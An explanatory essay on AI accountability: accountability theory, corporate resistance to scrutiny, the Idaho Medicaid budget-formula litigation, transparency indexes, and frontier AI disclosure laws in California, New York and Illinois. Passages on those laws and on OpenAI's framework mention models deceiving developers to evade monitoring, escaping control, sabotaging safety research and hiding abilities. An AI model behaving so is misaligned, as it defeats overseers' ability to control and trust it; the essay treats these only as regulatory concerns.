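# Holding powerful AI developers and users to account when they resist outside scrutiny

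## What accountability requires, and where the power to refuse it comes from

AI accountability means that outsiders, including regulators, courts, auditors, legislatures, journalists and members of the public, can require those who build and use AI systems to explain what they did, and can make them bear some consequence if the explanation is inadequate. The main obstacle is that the companies and public bodies that owe the explanation usually hold the evidence needed to judge it, and many can withhold that evidence without much consequence.

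### Bovens's model

Writers on AI have borrowed much of their thinking about accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

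The definition excludes several practices that are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing a report to the general public does not qualify, because the report does not go to a particular body with the standing to question it. Transparency gives a forum information to use but cannot replace the forum. Consulting people before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability concerns past conduct, although actors who expect tough questioning often adjust their conduct beforehand.

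Scholars disagree over whether the definition needs consequences. Bovens holds that it does, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He counts informal consequences, such as damaging publicity, and consequences imposed by someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pressures the minister. Kun (2025) applies the model to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and puts the requirement more bluntly: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability."

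One of Kun's examples shows how the parts depend on each other. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job candidates for employers. The company explained its system to the researchers and helped them with the code. The researchers asked their own questions, including whether pymetrics correctly tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats it as a harm if one group's hiring rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Both sides agreed that pymetrics would have 30 days to address any bad findings before the researchers made them public, and the company passed the audit.

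If pymetrics had kept its code private, the researchers would have had to take its word that the tests worked. If it had handed over documents but chosen the questions, they could not have asked whether someone inside the company could manipulate a model into unfairness. And if the agreement had let it withhold the results, failing the audit would have had no consequences. In all three cases, pymetrics could still have advertised that independent researchers had audited it, a practice critics call audit-washing.

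### Who answers, and to whom

The actor is often a developer that trains a model, a deployer that puts it into a product or procedure, or a user that acts with it. One organisation can fill more than one role, and governments are often deployers and users.

Kun also describes how the Houston Independent School District evaluated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm that scored them on their pupils' progress in standardised tests. The firm that made the algorithm was the developer, the district deployed it as part of its evaluation procedure, and the district's managers used it when they relied on the scores to dismiss teachers or raise their pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated a score. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm, and the district stopped using it.

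Cases like this raise what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which an outsider struggles to work out who should answer for a decision that several people contributed to. A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation, which spares them from tracing individual blame. With AI, they must still decide which organisation to pursue. Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023), of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, told the US Department of Commerce that developers were offering advanced models as platforms for other firms to build on, with little thought about who would be responsible and liable.

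The forums differ in what they can do:

- Regulators inspect companies and public bodies, often under a specific statute, and many can impose penalties.
- Courts apply detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind.
- Auditors examine and report. They usually cannot enforce what they recommend.
- Legislatures question officials and executives, and can change the law.
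- The press has no formal powers, but bad publicity can end a career.
- Affected people can complain, organise, sue and vote.

Affected people are the weakest of these forums unless someone strengthens them. Bovens doubted that public panels and interest groups amounted to full accountability, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) sets out three conditions for the public to challenge an AI company's decisions effectively: people must be able to organise, power must be divided rather than held by the company alone, and information must be available from sources the company does not control.

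Answering to many forums also burdens the actor, because each forum wants different information and judges by different criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A company that complains about answering the same question for five bodies may have a fair point.

### Four sources of the power to refuse

Many industries readily accept outside checks. Makers of network equipment have their products tested for compatibility, Kun observes, because customers will not buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices, and vehicles are inspected because the law requires it. Kun thinks neither the market nor the law yet puts enough pressure on AI to ensure such checks reliably, and that powerful actors "might simply refuse". Four advantages make refusal possible.

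Control of the evidence comes before the others, since a forum that cannot see the conduct has nothing to judge. A clear recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, was studying how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could accelerate other AI developers. That may be an excellent reason, but readers outside the company have no way to check it.

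A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what an outsider can learn with access. For the review, METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and a good deal of other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

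Companies can pay lawyers to prolong a dispute and lobbyists to change the rules that govern it. US companies must disclose their federal lobbying, so that spending is easier to count than their legal spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). For the first quarter, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the total for 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million. These sums are a better measure of access to lawmakers than of hostility to oversight, since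 POGO notes that the companies take different positions on regulation and some favour more of it.

Dependence also protects developers from scrutiny, though less visibly. A customer or government that cannot easily replace its supplier has little reason to ask difficult questions, because it could do little with the answers. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes an AI market with only a handful of major firms, several of them linked by investment, and argues that start-ups cannot grow or reach customers without the largest firms' infrastructure.

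Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model the effect on customers mathematically. A vendor decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much effort to put into preventing harm. A deployer adopts the system and decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the evidence it yields lets the deployer recover some of its losses, and the cost of switching suppliers, *s*, reduces that recourse from δ to δ/(1 + *s*). As switching gets harder, the deployer monitors less, fewer failures come to light, and the vendor expects fewer penalties, so it puts less effort into prevention. The vendor still meets the visible documentation requirement that won it the contract, but does no more than that. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

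In their worked example, harm has a probability of 0.60 if the vendor does nothing to prevent it:

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit exposure | Vendor's prevention | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, with independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

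The values illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of a real market. Houston's school district could not inspect the software it had bought, which suggests that a public body can be in the same position as a private customer.

The last advantage is the ability to move or withhold investment. A company that can build its next data centre in another country has bargaining power before any hearing begins. Myers West wrote in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024) that the largest firms have more economic power than many nations and have shown they are willing to use it when policy threatens their business. She asks whether any single nation could restrain them alone. Her essay gives no worked case, and the evidence for this advantage is thinner than for the other three. The advantage also depends on a host that wants the investment. POGO reports that American data centres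 drew criticism from across the political spectrum in 2026, and a threat to build elsewhere gives a company no leverage over people who don't want the data centre.

### Two diagnoses

People who agree that AI companies escape scrutiny disagree about why, and the disagreement shapes which remedies they reach for.

One view is that accountability fails mainly because outsiders lack reliable information. They cannot see how a system works or what a company knows about it, so they cannot prove harms or check the company's claims. On this view, if independent people could verify those claims, existing courts, regulators, customers and journalists would do most of what else is needed to hold the company to account. Much policy reflects this view. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires audits of large online platforms and opens company data to approved researchers, and in 2023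 the US Commerce Department's inquiry into AI accountability focused on certifications, audits and assessments.

Decent evidence supports this diagnosis. Even critics of auditing accept that independent audits by journalists and researchers, such as Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial facial analysis systems, did much to raise public concern about AI. Companies have also given evaluators more access than a sceptic might have expected. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR states that, except where noted in the report, none of the four withheld information important to its conclusions. The diagnosis also has theoretical support. Burnat and Davidson prove that strong enough independent audit rights lead the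 vendor to the socially best level of prevention, however locked in its customers are. In their worked example, the audit alone would eliminate the harm, even with the switching cost left at 9.

The rival diagnosis is that the shortage of information is a symptom of an imbalance of power, which audits do not change. Its best-known advocate is the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, which made the case at length in 2023. Audits and impact assessments regulate a company's procedures but set no firm limit on what it may do, so a large firm can treat them as a routine business expense. Where the law leaves the standard vague, the company or its chosen auditor can focus the examination on whatever threatens the company least. Data access requirements leave the company in control of access, because it can dispute who counts as a researcher, object that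 a request is too burdensome, or claim that the findings are trade secrets.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute was disappointed by how heavily US Senator Chuck Schumer's effort on AI policy emphasized audits, because under-resourced outsiders would be left to police multibillion-dollar companies and find the harm they do. On this view, the worst problem is that audits use up political energy that might otherwise go into competition law or outright prohibitions.

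The institute objects to making audits the centre of policy, but it calls greater visibility into companies valuable and wants legal protection for good-faith researchers. It also approves of inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company has broken a clearly stated rule, as the Australian competition authority did when it examined the travel site Trivago's algorithms. METR's experience at Anthropic partly supports both sides. The company decided which evidence the public would see, but METR could still disclose this and publish an unwelcome judgement.

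Conner and colleagues took a position between the two. They expected audits to play a key part but not to be enough alone, and they also asked for direct regulation, including a federal privacy law, new antitrust laws and bans on certain dangerous uses.

In the audit part of Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor's effort to prevent harm equals its exposure to detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, up to the point where no harm remains. If the penalty is zero, no amount of auditing changes the vendor's behaviour, which is Bovens's point about consequences. The model treats the penalty and the strength of the audit right as set from outside. AI Now's objection applies to this assumption, since a company with enough influence over policy can bargain both of them down before any audit begins.

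## Recognising resistance and telling it from justified secrecy

An organisation that refuses to explain its AI system may have a good reason for secrecy or may only want to avoid criticism, and it will often give the same reasons in both cases. Outsiders therefore need to know the usual forms of resistance and how to test those reasons.

### Six common responses

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes in which affected people, campaign groups, workers or regulators made demands of the companies and public bodies behind an AI system. They found 87 distinct cases in the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms), two earlier academic collections and the news. They kept those in which an identifiable challenger made a specific demand of an identifiable target, which ruled out manifestos, scholarly criticism and general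 complaints online. They stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new kinds of challenge or response.

One researcher coded every case from press reports, official statements, regulators' findings and legal documents, and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first researcher had missed a source, and resolved the disagreements by gathering more evidence.

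Pi and colleagues sorted the replies from those challenged into six types. The counts below come from adding up their published table, and many cases involve more than one type.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the system | 20 | In 2020 an algorithm downgraded nearly 40% of A-level grades in the UK. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the system "robust" and "dependable". The government abandoned it within days. |
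| Avoiding scrutiny through opacity | 16 | In Peculiar, Missouri, non-disclosure agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents about a planned data centre. |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a fare, was a separate legal entity. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. |
| Denying or downplaying harm | 15 | Cruise, a self-driving car company, at first left out of its reports to California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. |
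| Restricting who may challenge, and where | 9 | São Paulo argued that Brazil's data protection law did not cover facial recognition in its metro. A court accepted a public security exemption, and the case is on appeal. |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | 6 | Amazon's French logistics company appealed against a €32 million fine for intrusive monitoring of workers and continued the practice meanwhile. |

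The counts are approximate. For example, Pi and colleagues describe Arkansas officials making exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system, but their table omits concession from that state's responses.

Each response weakens a different part of the relationship that Bovens described. An organisation that denies responsibility disputes that it is the actor who must answer. One that restricts challenges disputes the forum's standing, and one that relies on opacity keeps evidence from the forum. Organisations that deny harm or praise the system try to influence the judgement, and those that delay postpone the consequences.

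None of the six is proof of bad faith. A company that believes in its product will defend it, and a software supplier may be right that its customer made the harmful decision, although a court rejected that argument from Workday about its hiring tools. Detroit's police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on "poor investigative work" rather than on the facial recognition match behind it, and Pi and colleagues accept that such explanations are sometimes valid. In New Zealand, critics attacked a tool that took ethnicity into account when ranking patients for surgery. The health service dropped the tool even though a review had found it ethically justifiable.

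A better sign of evasion is a denial that changes only after someone else produces evidence against it. An executive at the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the charity acknowledged the problem only after others confirmed it. The New York police denied having an institutional relationship with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, until reporters showed otherwise.

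The sample cannot show how often organisations resist. Pi and colleagues used public sources, so their data leave out companies that quietly answer a complaint or silence it before anyone hears of it. Their sources also included earlier research on decisions to discontinue algorithms, which probably makes withdrawal look more common than it is.

### What affected the outcomes

Pi and colleagues identified five factors that helped or hindered the challengers:

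- whether the harm was concrete and traceable to someone's decision;
- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted publicity;
- what it would cost the organisation to give way, and whether it had an alternative ready;
- whether any forum could enforce a ruling against it;
- how the challengers framed the problem.

The A-level dispute ended quickly because most of these factors favoured the students. They could point to their own grades, the dispute drew national attention, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. Enforcement explains the different outcomes of two disputes over data. Authors who sued Anthropic for training on pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion under US copyright law, while Clearview AI has largely avoided paying its European fines by arguing that it is outside Europe's jurisdiction.

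The study also makes the stronger claim that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, so even a strong coalition cannot replace enforceable law. One of its own cases counts against this. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract, though no law compelled it to. The five factors are a sensible checklist for planning a challenge, but 43 hand-picked cases cannot show how much each one matters.

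Pi and colleagues also suggest that the decisive factor changes over time. Early on, challengers need to trace the harm to someone, and after they win, they need a way to enforce the result. Their main evidence is a lawsuit in Idaho that has lasted more than fourteen years.

### K.W. v. Armstrong

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for care that lets about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live at home or in the community rather than in an institution. Every year an assessor interviews each person and enters the answers into software, which sets a limit on their spending on care. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare sent notices of reduced budgets. The cuts were as high as 42%, according to the plaintiffs' complaint, quoted by Courthouse News.

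Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, asked how the state had calculated the new figures. He recalled in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) that officials replied, "we can't tell you that, it's a trade secret". This was a strange reason for a public agency to give, because the department had built the budget formula itself and had no competitors who might copy it.

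The plaintiffs sued in 2012, arguing that the state had violated due process, the constitutional rule that a government must follow fair procedures before it takes away something a person is entitled to. US courts decide how much procedure is fair by weighing how much the decision matters to the person, how likely an error is and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. The argument was effective because the plaintiffs only had to show that people cannot contest a calculation they are not allowed to see, which required no proof about the formula itself. According to Eppink, the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula within a couple of weeks.

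The plaintiffs' original complaint already included the due process claim, although Pi and colleagues present it as a new framing adopted after the trade-secret claim blocked them. Eppink had first asked the state for an explanation, and he turned to the constitutional argument when it refused. The argument is also available to fewer people than the study implies. The due process clauses bind governments, so someone turned down by a private lender's model cannot use them against the lender.

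Disclosure allowed the plaintiffs' experts to analyse the formula, which started everyone with the same sum and adjusted it for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, among other adjustments. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Winmill (2016), the chief judge of Idaho's federal district court, described the formula's flaws. The department had started with the records of 3,512 participants, but its software could use only 733 because so many of the others contained errors or gaps. Department staff estimated that the formula gave up to 15% of participants too little, but the department had never checked the actual number. When participants could still request a human review, 62% of the reviewed budgets went up.

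Eppink told Stanley that he had asked each official he questioned under oath how the assessment became a dollar figure, and each had named a colleague who supposedly knew. By his account, the state had been keeping secret a formula that nobody in the department fully understood. He is the plaintiffs' lawyer, but the judge's findings about the missing checks fit his account.

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. Three months later, his *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) allowed anyone, not just participants, to inspect and copy the department's budget methods and the data behind them. The department may remove only information that would identify a Medicaid applicant or participant, or that a lawful privilege protects.

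Overcoming the refusal was expensive. Eppink estimated that testing the formula cost about $50,000. In 2016 Winmill awarded the plaintiffs about $400,000 in legal fees for four years' work, remarking that the department had fought them on every issue.

The plaintiffs had won but did not get a new tool. In a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the department agreed to replace the old tool, aiming for 2019. It had not finished by 2020, so the judge set a deadline of June 2022, which the department also missed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) explains why. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and federal officials wanted it to run the old and new tools side by side while the conditions on that money lasted. The department decided on its own to wait until March 2024, without looking for funds to run both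 tools or asking the judge for more time.

Meanwhile, the association that owned the replacement tool refused to let participants see the manual. The court ruled against that secrecy, the association stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again. In November 2024 the judge appointed a special master, an outside expert who supervises compliance for the court. In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

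The judge credited the state with serious efforts and did not think it had simply stalled. He called its claim of substantial compliance "a close call" and noted that the plaintiffs' own lawyers had sat on the group that reviewed the replacement tool. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements that reform whole departments. Delay can therefore defeat a court order even when much of the delay is not deliberate. In September 2025 the state was still choosing another tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), and Pi and colleagues found the work unfinished in 2026.

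Until the new system is ready, one provision keeps each participant's budget at the highest level that person has received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This limited the damage, and anyone negotiating a similar settlement should ask for a temporary rule like it, because it makes the organisation rather than the affected people pay for delay.

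### The case for secrecy

Idaho's trade-secret claim was weak, but AI companies have better reasons to withhold information, and a good mechanism has to respect them.

Trade secrets protect investment. A developer may spend years on a training method that a competitor could copy from a short description, and if any outsider could obtain the description, the developer would have less reason to do the work. Secrecy can also keep test results valid. The publisher of the questionnaire that Idaho's assessors used argued that free copying would cost it sales and let people prepare their answers in advance. Evaluators of AI models also worry about advance preparation, since a developer that obtains the test questions can train its model on them.

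Security is a developer's strongest reason to refuse to hand over a copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, train it to ignore its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. Every extra person or computer with access adds an opportunity for theft, so a developer can reasonably refuse to send the weights even to a regulator, which can usually answer its questions by testing the model on the developer's machines.

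Some evidence that a model is dangerous would be dangerous to publish. The public has good reason to know that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but if an evaluator publishes the prompts and answers that prove it, they might help someone make one. The evaluator can publish the finding and state its level of confidence while leaving out the details.

People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal troubles and family arguments without agreeing to let researchers or officials read the conversations. A company that resists a broad government demand for user records may be protecting its users from the state. But it can often still provide totals, or samples with identifying details removed.

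Legal privilege keeps communications between a client and a lawyer confidential when they are made to seek or give legal advice. Without it, executives would hesitate to ask whether a plan was lawful, and more of them would break the law by mistake. The privilege covers the advice but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a bad test result by copying its lawyers into an email about it.

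Answering overlapping demands also takes time, often from the people who know most about a model's risks, and a small developer has fewer such people to spare. Each body that holds a copy of sensitive material must keep it secure. These are good reasons to let several bodies share one detailed answer, but not to refuse to answer.

Most of these reasons for secrecy are much stronger against publication than against examination by one trustworthy outsider. For example, competitors learn nothing from an auditor who keeps the company's secrets. Legal advice is the main exception, because showing it to even one outsider can put legal privilege at risk.

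### Four questions for any refusal

The following questions turn that distinction into a test.

1. Is the ground specific? The organisation should be able to say what harm disclosure would cause, who would cause it and which material would make it possible. "Proprietary" and "security reasons" are only labels until it does.
2. Would a confidential reviewer meet the concern? The requester should offer conditions, such as a signed undertaking or secure access on the company's premises. An organisation that rejects every reviewer on any terms needs a further reason.
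3. Is the withheld part no larger than the ground requires? A risk to privacy justifies removing names from a report, but not withholding the report.
4. Can someone independent check the claim? A judge, regulator or auditor should be able to read the material and say whether the reason holds.

A refusal that fails one of these is not necessarily dishonest, but the failure shows the requester what to ask for next.

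Two refusals in the Idaho case concerned copyrighted assessment material, and only one of them passes. In that one, the publisher objected to letting the general public copy its questionnaire. A company executive gave two specific reasons in a written declaration: the company could lose sales, and people could be coached on their answers. Winmill had the questionnaire, so he could judge the claim for himself. He thought a protective order, which limits what recipients may do with a document, would meet much of the concern, especially if participants received only the pages they needed. Under the settlement, participants could get copies of their completed questionnaires on request after signing a form with a copyright warning. The public's right to inspect the budget methods did not extend to the questionnaire.

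The state had restricted the questionnaire more than the publisher's reasons required. It let participants look at the questionnaire but barred them from using it in appeal hearings. As Winmill pointed out, participants then could not prove that an assessor had made a mistake in it, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

The reasons given for withholding the replacement tool's manual sound specific but do not justify secrecy. The owner, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, said that the manual was proprietary and that only trained assessors should use it. But the association was selling the manual on its public website, where nothing explicitly prevented anyone from buying it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023).

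The plaintiffs asked only that participants be allowed to see the manual once the assessment was over, they had received notice of a reduced budget, and they had signed an acknowledgment of the copyright. The association would not allow this "under any circumstances". It refused to release any of the manual, rather than withholding particular pages, and the court noted that no representative of the association had testified. The judge, who had a sealed copy, found that the manual contained scoring guidance that participants might need to challenge an assessor. She wrote that a complete ban on access "defies logic". The department had been willing to share the manual, but it depended on a supplier that could withdraw, and it had not asked about access when it chose the tool.

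Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's 2026 assessment is harder to classify. The company had a specific worry that the evidence might help other developers, and METR had read the material in confidence. But readers of the published version cannot tell whether a smaller cut would have been enough. METR is the obvious body to ask because it has seen both versions.

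## Writing disclosure and incident-reporting duties

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish certain facts or send them to a government body. An incident-reporting duty requires the same for particular events, such as the theft of a model. Neither would be necessary if companies volunteered the information, and a well-known economic argument predicts that most will.

### The unraveling argument

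In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will usually do so, because buyers take silence as a bad sign. Economists call this result unraveling, since the sellers with the best goods disclose first, then the best of those still silent, and so on down.

Suppose AI companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay more for a safer product. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume every company scores the average, 50, so each company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent companies score between 0 and 50 and assume they score 25, which gives every company above 25 a reason to publish. The assumed score falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after five rounds only companies below about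 3 have not published.

The prediction depends on several assumptions, and most of them fail for AI. One is that publishing is free, which is rarely true. If publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, companies that score below 20 stay quiet. A company that scores 20 would be left with 10 after the cost, and customers would assume it scored 10 if it stayed quiet along with everyone below it. At a cost of 25 points, companies below 50 stay quiet, and at a cost of 50, nobody publishes. Training data is probably the clearest example of a costly disclosure. A developer that lists its sources shows competitors what to collect and tells copyright owners whose work it used. Anthropic's billion-dollar settlement with authors suggests how expensive a copyright claim can become.

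Customers can also infer less from silence when they don't know whether a company has a result to hide. Suppose there is an even chance that a company never ran the safety test. The silent companies then include both those that did not test, which are average, and those that tested and disliked the result. With the same spread of scores and no cost of publishing, a company that has tested does best to stay silent if it scored below about 41. A company that expects a bad result can avoid having one to hide by not testing.

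Customers must also be able to check what a company publishes, or a company that scores poorly can claim a high score. They must also care about what they find. Someone who buys an AI model to write software may not pay more for a lower risk that it helps a stranger build a weapon, and the weapon's victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

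*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies publish about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Of its 100 questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks; and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company's score is the number of questions on which its disclosures meet the index's criteria.

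The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to report on their own practices. Six of the scored companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not submit a report, so the researchers collected the public information on them. They used AI agents to help with the search and checked everything the agents found.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points from 2024 to 2025, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

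Changes in method explain part of the movement in scores. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from letting companies supply new information in their own reports. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added several companies, including two Chinese ones. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

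The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most published the results of many tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which readers need to know before trusting a test score.

The pattern fits the unraveling argument in one respect. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about what went into the model, according to Stanford CRFM's results page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Corporate buyers are more likely than consumers to ask such questions and to refuse a supplier that won't answer, though the index cannot show that this caused the difference. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google,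 Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. The researchers do not expect the market to improve transparency on many of the topics.

The index counts disclosures and does not measure safety, so IBM's 95 does not make its models safer than Anthropic's.

### The duties in three states

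California, New York and Illinois require some of this disclosure by law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53's structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the three laws have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in these states as well as everywhere else.

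All three cover frontier developers, which are those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The central concept is catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

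A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the protection of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

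| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks from January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | As in California |
| Published with each new model | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
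| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Summary to the state every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | As in New York |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
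| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The wording of the deadline matters as much as its length. A company that is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident, even if it already has reason to believe that one occurred. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed following California, which allows 15 days and requires a definite incident. Legislators negotiated the shorter period and the earlier trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

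The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a statement naming its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries before it operates a frontier model in the state. This helps with the problem of many hands, since the state knows from the start whom to approach. Illinois has a similar requirement.

Developers may redact published documents only as much as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. But neither California nor New York appoints anyone to compare the published and full versions, so the developer judges its own redactions unless an investigator demands the original.

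The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

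SB 53 originally covered more incidents, but amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

An incident report can be very short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a brief, plain description. The developer does not have to explain what caused the incident or what it has done to prevent another. The reports are exempt from public records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. The public receives only anonymised totals once a year, and because there are so few frontier developers, those totals may have to be vague to preserve anonymity.

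### When the company writes the standard

The framework duty requires a developer to follow the framework it wrote. The first public dispute about this duty began in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework, which means it might enable significant cyber harm.

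The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to the group, the framework required special safeguards to prevent a model in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

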